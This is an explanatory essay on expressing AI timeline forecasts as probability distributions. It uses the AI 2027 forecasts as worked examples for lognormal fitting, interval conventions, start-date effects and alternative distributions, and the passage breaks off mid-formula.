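# Representing AI timeline forecasts as probability distributions

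## What a timeline distribution has to state

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, such as being able to do all the coding work at an AI company. The evidence doesn't determine the exact date, so a careful forecaster gives a probability for every date instead of naming a single year. A timeline distribution is this probability distribution over the date of the milestone or, equivalently, over the time until it. Published forecasts usually give only a middle year and a range around it.

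One detailed set of such forecasts accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others released in April 2025. In the scenario, an AI company has a "superhuman coder" by March 2027, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a real company would have one and published their input ranges, reasons and simulation code.

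### Reading a distribution

Take an invented case. A forecaster gives some milestone a 10 percent chance of arriving within 2 years, 50 percent within 5 years and 90 percent within 20. Write T for the time until the milestone. Each of these statements is a value of the cumulative probability

F(t) = P(T ≤ t),

the probability that the milestone has arrived by time t. So F(2) = 0.10, F(5) = 0.50 and F(20) = 0.90. F never falls, since a milestone that has arrived by year 5 has also arrived by year 20, and a subtraction gives the probability of any period: the chance of arrival between years 5 and 20 is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40.

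A percentile gives the date by which the forecast reaches a given probability of arrival. In a forecast with a 10th percentile of 2 years, a 50th percentile (the median) of 5 years and a 90th percentile of 20 years, the 80 percent interval runs from 2 to 20 years, with a one-in-ten chance of an earlier arrival and a one-in-ten chance of a later one. Forecasters often write "80% CI", for confidence interval. This label is slightly misleading, because a confidence interval in statistics is calculated from a sample of data, while a timeline interval describes what somebody believes.

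The density is the slope of F, which gives how much probability falls on each year. Three points on F are not enough to determine the density, so suppose the forecaster fills in the rest like this.

| Period | Probability | Density (per year) | Cumulative probability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Year 2 | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Year 3 | 15% | 15% | 25% |
| Year 4 | 14% | 14% | 39% |
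| Year 5 | 11% | 11% | 50% |
| Years 6–10 | 22% | 4.4% | 72% |
| Years 11–20 | 18% | 1.8% | 90% |
| Years 21–60 | 10% | 0.25% | 100% |

The mode, where the density is highest, lies in the third year. The median is 5 years. The mean, which is the sum of all possible times weighted by their probabilities, is 9.8 years when calculated from the midpoint of each period. All three are averages of the same distribution, but the mean is more than three times the mode.

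The mean, median and mode differ because the milestone cannot arrive sooner than now but can arrive very late, which gives the density a hump near the start and a long tail to the right. The mode does not depend on the tail. The median depends on how much probability lies in the tail but not on how far out it lies. The mean depends on both, and the last 10 percent of probability contributes 4 of its 9.8 years. If the bottom row of the table extended to year 200 instead of year 60, the mean would rise to 16.8 years, while the mode, the median and the 80 percent interval would not change. This is a good reason to state timelines in percentiles. The mode can also mislead, because year 3 is the most likely single year in the example, yet the odds are three to one that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of it.

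Published forecasts show the same spread. For one of their two models, Lifland and Jurkovic's page gives a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, with 2027 as the most likely year. When Lifland revised that model in May 2025, the median moved to March 2030, but the most likely year hardly shifted, with 2027 and 2028 now about equally likely. Readers who see only one of these numbers can easily take it for the other. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 correction by AI Futures Project, the group behind that scenario, lists newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, that compared the group's old most likely year with an output of its new model and reported the difference as a delay. The new figure was the date the model gives when every input is set to its median value, which is not a mode and can differ a good deal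 from the median of many simulated dates. The group conceded that it had not reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently.

### Lognormals, point masses and mixtures

Most published AI timelines of this kind use a small stock of shapes. The commonest is the lognormal, the distribution of a positive quantity whose logarithm follows the normal bell curve:

ln T = μ + σZ,

where Z is a standard normal variable, μ sets the middle and σ the width. A normal distribution is symmetrical in additions, a lognormal in multiplications: taking less than half the median time is exactly as likely as taking more than double. That suits waiting times, which are never negative and sometimes very long. It also means that the median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the interval, the square root of their product. Lifland and Jurkovic's estimate for one step, learning to handle complex codebases,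 runs from 0.5 to 18 months, which puts the median at 3. The invented forecast is not a lognormal, since its upper end lies a factor of 4 above the median and its lower end only a factor of 2.5 below.

A point mass is a positive probability on one exact value:

P(T = c) = p.

A point mass of p at c appears on a graph of F as a vertical jump of height p. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used one in *Takeoff Forecast* for the time between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher, an AI that does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, faster and in many copies. The first superhuman coder may already be such a researcher, so they gave a 15 percent chance to a time of exactly zero, which a smooth curve cannot represent. "Never" is a point mass at infinity. If half of the last 10 percent in the invented forecast goes to "never", F levels off at 95 percent instead of 100. The median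 is still 5 years and the 90th percentile still 20, but the mean is no longer finite.

A mixture combines several scenarios, each with a weight w (its probability) and its own distribution:

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + …, with weights that add up to 1.

Suppose the invented forecaster had two equally likely scenarios in mind. In the fast one, the milestone has a 20 percent chance of arriving within 2 years, 90 percent within 5 and 100 percent within 20. In the slow one, the figures are 0, 10 and 80 percent. The averages are 10, 50 and 90 percent, which match the original forecast. This method averages the probabilities at each date, not the dates themselves. It also differs from adding durations, which is correct when one stage has to follow another.

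### Milestone, assumptions and unit

None of these numbers means anything until the forecaster has said what is to arrive, under which conditions, and in what kind of time.

The choice of milestone alone can move a forecast by decades. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task and, separately, when labor would be fully automated, which also requires employers to deploy the machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports median answers of 2047 and 2116, respectively. It adds that framing the question differently can shift answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

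Lifland and Jurkovic therefore define the superhuman coder in detail. With 5 percent of its computing power, the leading AI company could run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would do the coding tasks of AI research thirty times as fast as the best engineer. They forecast when the company will have such a system internally, which may be months before the public sees it. The group's newer model instead forecasts an "automated coder", an AI that the leading company would choose to keep for coding over its human software engineers. Lifland considers the superhuman coder a somewhat stronger milestone. The difference between a 2025 median and a 2026 median may therefore reflect the new definition as well as a change in the forecasters' views.

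Assumptions turn a forecast into a conditional one. Lifland and Jurkovic exclude large catastrophes (they name a solar flare, a pandemic and nuclear war), any slowdown that a government imposes or the companies choose, and major disruptions of the supply chain. Their numbers are values of P(T ≤ t | A), where A stands for a world without such events. A reader who wants the plain probability has to put the excluded cases back:

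P(T ≤ t) = P(A) · P(T ≤ t | A) + P(not A) · P(T ≤ t | not A).

A hypothetical forecast might give a milestone a 50 percent chance of arriving within 5 years if nobody slows AI down, and a 20 percent chance if somebody does. If the chance of a slowdown is 30 percent, the unconditional probability that the milestone arrives within 5 years is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41.

Forecasters can lose track of whether their forecasts allow for slowdowns. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not been clear about this. Its supplementary materials implied that its forecasts did allow for slowdowns, while some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed the opposite. It has since forecast what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. In the project's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected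 the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The blogger thezvi responded in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, putting the chance for 2027 somewhat under 50 percent. He did not state that condition in the same sentence, but added that collective action to limit the pace would lengthen timelines. The gap between the two forecasts may come partly from disagreement about technology and partly from a difference in what they condition on, and readers cannot separate the two from the figures alone.

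The unit of time causes the largest misreadings. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher takes 4 years, if it takes any time at all, with an 80 percent interval of 1.5 to 10. These are years of work by humans alone with a fixed supply of hardware. In calendar time their median is 0.3 years, because they expect AI to speed up the research fivefold at the start of the step and twenty-five-fold at the end. The two medians are roughly consistent, since 4 years divided by 5 is about ten months, 4 years divided by 25 is about two months, and 0.3 years is between three and four months. The last step, to superintelligence, has a median of 95 human-only years and an upper bound of a million, but its median start and end dates are November 2027 and April 2028.

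Lifland and Jurkovic use two more units. They measure the remaining gaps in months of progress at the 2024 pace, and the length of tasks in working time, with 2,000 hours to the year. When Lifland requires a "10 years" time horizon for the superhuman coder, he means that the AI can complete tasks that would take a skilled human ten working years, not a ten-year wait. A forecast in calendar time also needs a starting date, because the deadline in "within 5 years" depends on when the forecast was made.

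### The same person, two answers

Lifland and Jurkovic ran two models. One extends the trend in the length of tasks that AIs can complete. The other estimates when AIs will max out RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and then adds the time to close the gaps between that benchmark and real work. Lifland and Jurkovic also each gave an "all-things-considered" forecast, a personal judgment that also accounts for factors outside the models. Three professionals from the forecasting company FutureSearch contributed a joint column. The entries are medians for the superhuman coder, with 80 percent intervals in brackets.

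| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension, April 2025 | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Time-horizon extension, May 2025 | 2029 (2026 to 2052) | – | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 | 2030 (2026 to 2095) | – | – |
| All things considered, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

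In April 2025, Lifland's own median was 2030, while his models gave medians of 2027 and 2028. He later explained that he had allowed for the models being flawed or incomplete. Jurkovic's own median differed from that of his benchmarks-and-gaps model by only one year, and his personal interval was narrower than the model's, so an all-things-considered forecast need not be wider than a model's forecast.

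A model's interval covers uncertainty about the inputs but not the chance that the model itself is wrong. In December 2025 the forecasters disclosed a programming error that had shifted this model's median by about nine months. By August 2026 Lifland thought his own forecast of 2030 looked better than the model's December 2028, but three months later he and his colleagues expected an even stronger milestone in 2027.

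A forecaster's cumulative probabilities can also differ from the model's. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in 2026, had a model output of 70 percent for the automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He found this too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent. The second change nearly doubles the probability that the automated coder arrives after January 2035.

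To turn raw judgments into numbers like these, the forecaster first states an interval for each uncertain time and fits a curve to it, then combines the scenarios by weight, and then adds up the stages that must follow one another. It makes sense to pool the result with other models and other people's forecasts only after these steps. As months pass without the milestone, or new evidence comes in, the forecaster updates the distribution, checks whether its intervals have been wide enough, and reports it with the milestone, assumptions and unit.

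## From an 80 percent interval to a lognormal

For most uncertain times, a forecaster gives only an 80 percent interval, from a lower bound L to an upper bound U. A lognormal has two parameters, so these two bounds determine it.

### The formulas

In a standard normal distribution, 10 percent of the probability lies below −1.2816 and 10 percent above 1.2816. Since ln T = μ + σZ, the bounds satisfy

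ln L = μ − 1.2816σ

ln U = μ + 1.2816σ.

Adding the two equations removes σ, and subtracting them removes μ:

μ = (ln L + ln U) / 2

σ = (ln U − ln L) / (2 × 1.2816).

The other summary figures follow from these:

median = e^μ = √(LU)

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

mode = median × e^(−σ²).

The mean exceeds the median because a positive value of Z adds more time than a negative value of the same size removes. The mode is the value of t that maximizes the log density, which is −ln t − (ln t − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. The squared term alone would put the peak at the median, but the −ln t term moves it to ln t = μ − σ². This happens because equal steps in ln t cover less time when t is small, which raises the density there.

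For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80 percent interval of 1.5 to 10 years of human-only work for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher. The logarithms of the bounds are 0.405 and 2.303, so μ is 1.354 and σ is 1.897 / 2.563 = 0.74. The fitted distribution has a median of 3.9 years, a mean of 5.1 and a mode of 2.2. Their stated median of 4 years agrees with the fit, but the formulas use only the bounds, so a stated median that contradicted the interval would not change the result.

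With μ and σ in hand, the forecaster can read off any cumulative probability:

F(t) = Φ((ln t − μ) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal. The chance that the step takes less than a year comes to 3.4 percent, and the chance that it takes more than 20 years to 1.3 percent. The middle half of the distribution runs from 2.4 to 6.4 years.

The value of σ depends only on the ratio of U to L, and when that ratio is large, the mode, median and mean are far apart. Here are four of the intervals behind *AI 2027*, all fitted the same way.

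| Estimate | 80 percent interval | σ | Mode | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the time horizon, March 2025 | 2.5 to 9 months | 0.50 | 3.7 months | 4.7 months | 5.4 months |
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 1.5 to 10 years | 0.74 | 2.2 years | 3.9 years | 5.1 years |
| Reaching the required cost and speed (Lifland) | 1 to 48 months | 1.51 | 0.7 months | 6.9 months | 21.7 months |
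| Time horizon a superhuman coder needs (Lifland) | 1 month to 1,200 years | 3.74 | 1 minute | 10 years | 10,700 years |

The mode drops below L once U is more than about 27 times L, and the mean rises above U once U is more than about 700 times L. The bottom row, which is in working time, passes both limits. Its mode of one minute is absurd as a best guess, because Lifland and Jurkovic took AIs to have a 15-minute time horizon already. The mode is this low because it depends on the scale. The same distribution plotted against the logarithm of the horizon peaks at 10 years. The median is 10 years on either scale, and for intervals this wide it is worth quoting but the mean and mode are not.

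### Reading 80 percent as 90

The number 1.2816 applies to 80 percent intervals. For a 90 percent interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, the number is 1.6449. Popular forecasting tools assume 90 percent intervals. In Squiggle, a small programming language for estimates with uncertainty, typing two numbers with "to" between them creates a lognormal with a 90 percent interval, according to an older copy of its documentation. Guesstimate's *input types*, a help page for a spreadsheet that works with ranges, also places the left endpoint at the 5th percentile and the right endpoint at the 95th.

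Copying an interval from *AI 2027* into one of these tools therefore gives a narrower distribution than the forecasters meant. For an interval of 1.5 to 10 years, the difference looks like this.

| | Read as 80 percent | Read as 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Mode | 2.2 years | 2.8 years |
| Median | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| Mean | 5.1 years | 4.6 years |
| Chance of less than 1 year | 3.4% | 0.9% |
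| Chance of more than 10 years | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of more than 20 years | 1.3% | 0.2% |

The median is the same in both columns, so a user who checks only the median won't notice the mistake. The error is in the tails and grows with distance from the median. The mistake halves the chance of exceeding the upper bound and reduces the chance of exceeding twice the upper bound by a factor of six.

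The user can easily fix this by entering μ and σ directly, which in Squiggle means typing lognormal(1.354, 0.740), or by widening the interval before entering it. The wider bounds are the median divided by e^(1.6449σ) and the median multiplied by e^(1.6449σ). In this example they are 1.15 and 13.1 years, and a tool that reads them as a 90 percent interval will reproduce the intended curve.

Analytica's *Log-normal distribution*, a page of documentation for a modelling program, explains how to build the curve from a median m and a 95th percentile p95. It computes the geometric standard deviation, e^σ, as (p95/m)^0.608, where the exponent is 1/1.6449. A forecaster who has a 90th percentile instead needs an exponent of 1/1.2816, or 0.780. In medical statistics the usual interval is 95 percent, which puts 1.96 in the formula, and a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 10 years would give a σ of only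 0.48. A range without a stated percentage could thus mean any of three quite different distributions, depending on whether it is read as an 80, 90 or 95 percent interval.

### Why a lognormal

A waiting time cannot be negative, but a normal distribution with an 80 percent interval of 1.5 to 10 years puts 4 percent of its probability below zero. With an interval of 0.5 to 18 months, it puts 9 percent below zero.

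Forecasters also tend to think about unfamiliar quantities in factors. Lifland arrived at his 0.5 to 18 months for handling complex codebases by guessing 3 months and adding "a factor of 6 on each side". Vivarium Research's *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty*, a guide for people who build health simulations, recommends the lognormal for positive, unbounded quantities. By its simple check, the lognormal is probably a good model of the uncertainty if a published estimate lies close to the square root of the product of its bounds. This check is useful only when somebody arrived at the estimate independently of the bounds. Lifland and Jurkovic use the geometric mean of the bounds as the median for most of their gaps, so those gaps pass automatically.

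A lognormal also arises as the product of many positive, independent variables, which is how Guesstimate describes it. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the variables' logarithms, and a sum of many independent terms tends towards a normal distribution, whatever the distribution of each term. If the variables are lognormal, the product of even two or three is exactly lognormal, and its μ and σ² are the sums of the variables' μ and σ² values.

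One of Lifland's gap estimates has this structure. He was estimating how much longer AIs would need before they could work without external feedback, such as tests that check their code. He guessed that removing intermediate feedback on RE-Bench would add 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real tasks are much harder to evaluate, and then by 10 to 50 percent, because AIs would already have closed much of the gap by that point. If each range is the 80 percent interval of an independent lognormal, the medians are 4.2 months, 4.5 and 0.22, and their product is 4.2 months. The values of σ are 1.13, 0.63 and 0.63, which combine to √(1.13² + 0.63² + 0.63²) = 1.44. This gives an 80 percent interval of 0.7 to 27 months.

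Multiplying the three lower bounds and the three upper bounds would have given 0.2 to 90 months. That is much too wide for an 80 percent interval, unless the factors rise and fall together, because reaching either end takes three unlikely values at once. Lifland asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to combine his ranges. It returned 0.8 to 45 months, which he adopted because it seemed "roughly right". The median of his interval is 6 months, over 40 percent longer than the calculated 4.2 months. The discrepancy matters less than it would in a measurement because his inputs were guesses, but a forecaster can do this calculation exactly in a few lines.

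The argument from multiplication does not extend to the total time for a milestone that requires several stages in sequence, because the stages' durations add up and a sum of lognormals is not itself lognormal.

### Objections to the tails

Some forecasters accept the lognormal as a starting point but think both tails are too thin. In the example of 1.5 to 10 years, the fitted curve gives a chance of about one in 3,600 that the step takes more than 50 years, and about one in 180,000 that it takes more than a century. It gives a chance of about one in 9,000 that the step takes less than three months.

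It's hard to believe that anybody knows enough about future AI research to offer such odds. The forecaster stated only the 10th and 90th percentiles. Everything beyond them comes from the shape of the curve, and the fit makes no allowance for an unforeseen obstacle to the whole approach. It is better to give such an obstacle, or an unforeseen shortcut, its own scenario and probability than to widen the interval, which would also change the part of the distribution that the forecaster did think about.

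The lognormal's right tail can also be too thick. The mean of 10,700 years in the earlier table comes from a few enormous values that Lifland probably did not have in mind when he chose his bounds. These values need not matter in a simulation, since they hardly affect the percentiles of the final date. The thickness of the left tail affects a forecast more, because short times produce early arrival dates.

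### A lognormal over dates needs a starting date

A lognormal describes a duration, so when a forecaster states the bounds as calendar dates, someone has to choose a start date. That choice changes the curve even if the bounds stay the same.

Lifland and the FutureSearch forecasters gave such an interval for RE-Bench, the starting point of their benchmarks-and-gaps model. They forecast when an AI would "saturate" the benchmark, which they defined as an average score of 1.5, roughly what the best human achieves. The best AI at the time scored about 0.6. Their forecast was a lognormal with an 80 percent interval from 1 September 2025 to 1 January 2031.

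The interval was a judgment. Lifland and Jurkovic had also fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores, assuming a ceiling of about 2.0, which put saturation in 2026. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal pointed out that the simulation didn't use the fitted curve, and that the curve's results depended heavily on the assumed ceiling, because with a ceiling of 1.4 no AI would ever reach 1.5. The forecasters replied that they prefer to allow intuitive adjustments to a quantitative fit. That seems reasonable here, because the range from the fit reflected only uncertainty about the ceiling, and Lifland and Jurkovic had warned that it did not represent what they believed. But the saturation date therefore depends on the hand-set bounds and on the starting date used to convert them into durations.

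The table gives the fit for three starting dates. All three curves have exactly the same 80 percent interval.

| Clock starts | Mode | Median | Chance of saturation by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2025 | October 2025 | October 2026 | 55% |
| 1 January 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 50% |
| 1 January 2020 | May 2027 | November 2027 | 32% |

For the April start, the bounds are 0.42 and 5.75 years away. Their geometric mean is 1.55 years, which puts the median in October 2026. For the start in 2020, the bounds are 5.67 and 11 years away, and their geometric mean is 7.89 years. As the start moves further into the past, the ratio of the two durations approaches 1, the curve loses its skew, and the median approaches the midpoint of the interval, in May 2028. As the start moves towards 1 September 2025, the shorter duration approaches zero and the median approaches that date.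 The stated interval is therefore compatible with medians spanning more than two and a half years.

The choice of start date matters much less for narrow intervals. Jurkovic expected saturation between August 2025 and November 2026. Moving the start date from April 2025 back to January 2020 shifts the lognormal's median only from December 2025 to March 2026.

The best starting date is normally the day of the forecast. An earlier start gives some probability to dates when the forecaster already knows the event didn't happen. For example, with a start date of January 2020, the fitted curve gives a 6 percent chance that an AI had saturated RE-Bench before April 2025, although none had.

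The evidence about which start date the published code used is indirect and somewhat inconsistent. titotal noted that the code seemed to start each simulation at the computer's current date, and worried that the same calculation would give different answers on different days. But titotal also put Lifland's median time to saturation at about 1.8 years. The median is 2.0 years counting from 1 January 2025 and 1.55 years counting from 1 April, so 1.8 implies a start in February 2025 and a median around December 2026. titotal was writing months later, when starting from the current date would have given a clearly shorter time. One possible explanation is that the forecasters converted their dates into durations once, early in 2025, and the code then counted those durations from whatever day it ran.

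In that case, running the code a month later would make every saturation date a month later. If the code instead recalculated the durations from the calendar dates, a later run would give an earlier median. A run on 1 August 2025 would put the median in April 2026, six months earlier than a run on 1 April would. On 1 September the fit would fail, because the lower bound would be zero years away and zero has no logarithm. Neither behavior reflects new evidence about AI. A published lognormal over dates should therefore come with a fixed starting date.

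### Peter Johnson's criticism

Peter Johnson, whose suggestions led Lifland to revise the models in May 2025, argued in an online exchange with him that the lognormal is the wrong distribution for a doubling time and that it made very fast AI progress look too likely.

The doubling time is how long AI progress takes to double the time horizon. As of March 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic put it at 2.5 to 9 months, based on data from METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities. In that data, the time horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019 but every 3.5 months since the start of 2024. For the period after RE-Bench saturation, their benchmarks-and-gaps model uses a much wider interval of 0.5 to 18 months. They chose it because the trend might have accelerated by then, or possibly slowed, and because RE-Bench tasks might not follow the same trend as METR's full collection. They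 also thought that extending METR's trend would probably overshoot the milestone they had in mind, so the doubling time should be shorter.

Two of the three reasons are at least partly arguments for faster doubling, and the median doubling time falls from 4.7 to 3.0 months. But the mean rises from 5.4 to 8.0 months. The 10th percentile falls to a fifth of its previous value, while the 90th only doubles. Johnson found it odd to call this a speed-up, since the average doubling takes longer and the big change is at the fast end.

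#### The inverse Gaussian alternative

Johnson proposed the inverse Gaussian distribution instead. It describes how long a quantity takes to first reach a given level when it rises at a steady average rate with random fluctuations. Marshall and Olkin (2007) trace the distribution to Schrödinger and Smoluchowski, who each derived it in 1915 while studying Brownian motion with drift.

A doubling time can be a waiting time of this kind. Suppose the logarithm of the time horizon rises by g per month on average, with random fluctuations whose variance is s² per month. The horizon has doubled when its logarithm has risen by ln 2, and the time until this first happens follows an inverse Gaussian distribution. *Doubling Times in Finance*, a University of Sydney thesis, shows that normally distributed investment returns also lead to inverse Gaussian doubling times, and Buchen, Partington and colleagues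 (2017) find that this is approximately true for any distribution of returns.

In a form studied by the statistician Tweedie, the density of the inverse Gaussian is

f(x) = √(λ / 2πx³) · exp(−λ(x − m)² / 2m²x).

Here m is the mean and λ is a measure of relative precision, so a larger λ means a narrower curve. For a doubling time, m = (ln 2)/g and λ = (ln 2)²/s². Setting the variance, m³/λ, equal to that of the lognormal gives λ = m/(e^(σ²) − 1). The interval of 2.5 to 9 months then gives m = 5.4 and λ = 18.9, and the interval of 0.5 to 18 months gives m = 8.0 and λ = 1.3.

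Lifland had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, plot one such pair of curves, using the parameters for 2.5 to 9 months. He found the curves very similar and asked Johnson how much the choice mattered. Johnson answered that only the wider interval was a problem. The two curves for that interval compare as follows:

| Doubling time after RE-Bench saturation | Lognormal | Inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance |
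|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.5 months | 0.44 months |
| Median | 3.0 months | 2.1 months |
| 90th percentile | 18 months | 18.7 months |
| Mean | 8.0 months | 8.0 months |
| Chance of less than 0.1 months | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| Chance of less than 1 month | 22% | 29% |

Johnson originally objected that the lognormal greatly inflates the chance of extremely fast doublings, but this is true only for doublings that take less than about eleven days. For longer times, up to well past the median, the inverse Gaussian gives the higher cumulative probability, so simply replacing the lognormal with it would have made the typical doubling faster.

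#### Noise or ignorance

For his better argument, he cited a requirement that the parameter ratio m/λ be much smaller than 2/ln 2 (about 2.9) for the inverse Gaussian to be a sensible model of doubling. The ratio is 0.28 for the interval of 2.5 to 9 months, but 6.1 for the interval of 0.5 to 18 months.

If many AI companies followed the same random process, their average time horizon would grow at a rate of g + s²/2, because lucky runs raise an average more than unlucky ones lower it. Johnson's condition amounts to the noise term, s²/2, being much smaller than the trend, g. The noise term is a tenth of the trend for the narrower interval and about twice the trend for the wider one. Johnson concluded that the "uncertainty" in the model had become the main cause of its fast timelines, when it should only have reflected a lack of knowledge. He compared this to turning up the noise in a stock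 market model and then being surprised that some companies' values shoot up.

Whether this is fair depends on what the interval describes. In the inverse Gaussian model, the trend is known and individual doublings vary by chance. Lifland and Jurkovic's simulation draws a doubling time once at the start of each run, and the whole run depends on it, so their interval describes uncertainty about the trend itself. The lognormal has an advantage for that purpose because the growth rate g = (ln 2)/(doubling time) is then also lognormal with the same σ, so a forecaster gets the same answer whether they think in doubling times or growth rates. Johnson said he needed to work out whether his objection still held under a different view of where the uncertainty came from, and later said he thought it did.

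The distinction has large consequences because random variation between doublings partly averages out over several of them, while uncertainty about a constant doubling time does not. In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, Lifland's median time horizon at RE-Bench saturation is 2.7 hours, and the median horizon required for the next step is 89 hours, about five doublings longer. If the doubling time stays constant within a run, so that one lognormal draw applies to all five doublings, the total has a 10th percentile of 2.5 months, a median of 15 and a 90th percentile of 90. With a separate inverse Gaussian draw for each doubling, these become 8, 25 and 88 months. The 90th percentile hardly changes, but the 10th more than triples. Almost all of this difference comes from drawing separately for each doubling, since the two distributions have nearly the same interval for a single doubling.

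The uncertainty presumably comes from both luck and ignorance. A single draw for the whole run is defensible, because nobody in 2025 knew the long-run trend and METR's data were not enough to show whether the faster pace since 2024 would last. But the interval then extends down to five consecutive doublings at two weeks each, which is a strong claim to base on what Lifland and Jurkovic call an intuitive aggregation of three adjustments.

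When Johnson questioned the shorter doubling time, Lifland asked him for arguments against the reasons behind it. Lifland also doubted that changing it would affect the result much, because most of the time in the benchmarks-and-gaps model comes from other steps. By titotal's count, the time-horizon step takes about 18 months and the remaining gaps take 24.5, so Lifland was right that it accounts for less than half, though it is still by far the largest single step. Lifland's May 2025 revision made changes that he credited entirely to Johnson's suggestions, but it did not change the distribution for doubling times.

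Johnson did not claim to have a neat fix. Keeping the mean at 8 months and cutting the noise to the level of the narrower interval would raise the median doubling time from 3 months to about 7, and the superhuman coder would arrive much later. He wanted a distribution with a similar median but a much less extreme 10th percentile, which he said would make him trust the model more and so put more weight on a superhuman coder before 2030. A lognormal can only partly meet these criteria, because its two bounds determine its median. Raising the lower bound from 0.5 months to 1 while keeping the median at 3 lowers the upper bound from 18 months to 9, so a forecaster who still believes the upper bound should be 18 months needs a different kind of distribution.

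## Fitting a curve to three or more stated points

Fitting a lognormal to an 80 percent interval does not use any median the forecaster states separately. If there is one, the first step is to check whether it agrees with the fitted median, √(LU).

### Six estimates from FutureSearch

In the estimates behind *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic set most of their own medians to √(LU). Two FutureSearch forecasters estimated the same gaps between RE-Bench saturation and the superhuman coder, but their medians don't follow this rule, so their forecasts are a good test case. The table gives their figures, as Lifland and Jurkovic list them, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The last column gives the probability that a lognormal fitted to the interval puts below the stated median, which would be 50 percent if the curve matched that median.

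| Gap | Stated median and 80 percent interval | √(LU) | Fitted probability at the stated median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several interacting projects | 2 (0.7 to 5.3) | 1.9 | 52% |
| Cost and speed | 13.5 (4.5 to 36) | 12.7 | 53% |
| Complex codebases | 11 (2.4 to 33.9) | 9.0 | 58% |
| Unforeseen gaps | 14.7 (2 to 58.8) | 10.8 | 59% |
| No external feedback | 18.3 (1.7 to 58) | 9.9 | 67% |
| Specialized skills | 2.4 (0.5 to 4.7) | 1.5 | 70% |

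The estimate for several interacting projects passes because its implied median of 1.9 rounds to the stated 2. The estimate for working without external feedback fails because its interval implies a median of 9.9 months, while the forecasters stated 18.3. All six stated medians are above √(LU), so the forecasters seem to have had in mind a distribution less skewed than a lognormal. The numbers combine two people's views, but that does not obviously explain the pattern, because averaging two lognormals percentile by percentile would push the median below √(LU).

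Lifland and Jurkovic fit the lognormals for these gaps to the intervals alone, so the median for this one becomes 9.9 months. The mean is about 26 months, which is plausible enough for these three numbers, because the lognormal's long right tail offsets its low median. But the gap would close within ten months in half of all simulated runs, and the forecasters thought this would happen in well under half of cases.

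### Shifting the lognormal

The simplest repair adds a third parameter, a shift θ:

T = θ + e^(μ + σZ).

If L, M and U are the stated 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, then M − θ has to be the geometric mean of L − θ and U − θ. Solving for θ gives

θ = (LU − M²) / (L + U − 2M)

μ = ln(M − θ)

σ = ln((U − θ) / (M − θ)) / 1.2816.

For 1.7, 18.3 and 58 months, θ is −10.2, μ is 3.35 and σ is 0.68. The curve passes through all three points, but it starts at −10.2 months and gives negative times a probability of 6.6 percent. The forecasters gave 10 percent to all times below 1.7 months, so the curve puts two thirds of that probability on impossible times.

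Discarding the negative draws in a simulation raises the 10th percentile from 1.7 months to 4.2 and the median from 18.3 to 20, so the curve no longer matches the stated points. Setting them to zero preserves the percentiles but adds a 6.6 percent chance that the gap takes no time, which nobody stated. The method works well for the estimate of 2 months, where the probability of a negative time is about 0.01 percent, but the shift there is only −0.15 months, so the method is hardly needed.

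The formula also fails when M is exactly halfway between L and U, because the denominator is then zero. The right curve in that case is a normal distribution. If M is above the midpoint, the lognormal has to be flipped so that its long tail points left.

### Other families

Survey researchers have often used the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

t^(k−1) · e^(−t/s),

with a shape k and a scale s. The Weibull distribution has an even simpler formula,

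F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/s)^k).

The Weibull and gamma distributions both start at zero and have thinner right tails than the lognormal. But each has only two parameters, so it can generally match two points and not three. Fitted to the interval of 1.7 to 58 months, the Weibull's median is 14.7 months and the gamma's is about 15. Both are closer to 18.3 than the lognormal's 9.9, but neither matches it.

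The metalog, which Keelin introduced in 2016, is more flexible. Its formula gives the percentile directly as a function of the cumulative probability y. For a quantity that cannot be negative, the version with three terms is

ln T = a₁ + a₂ ln(y/(1−y)) + a₃ (y − 0.5) ln(y/(1−y)).

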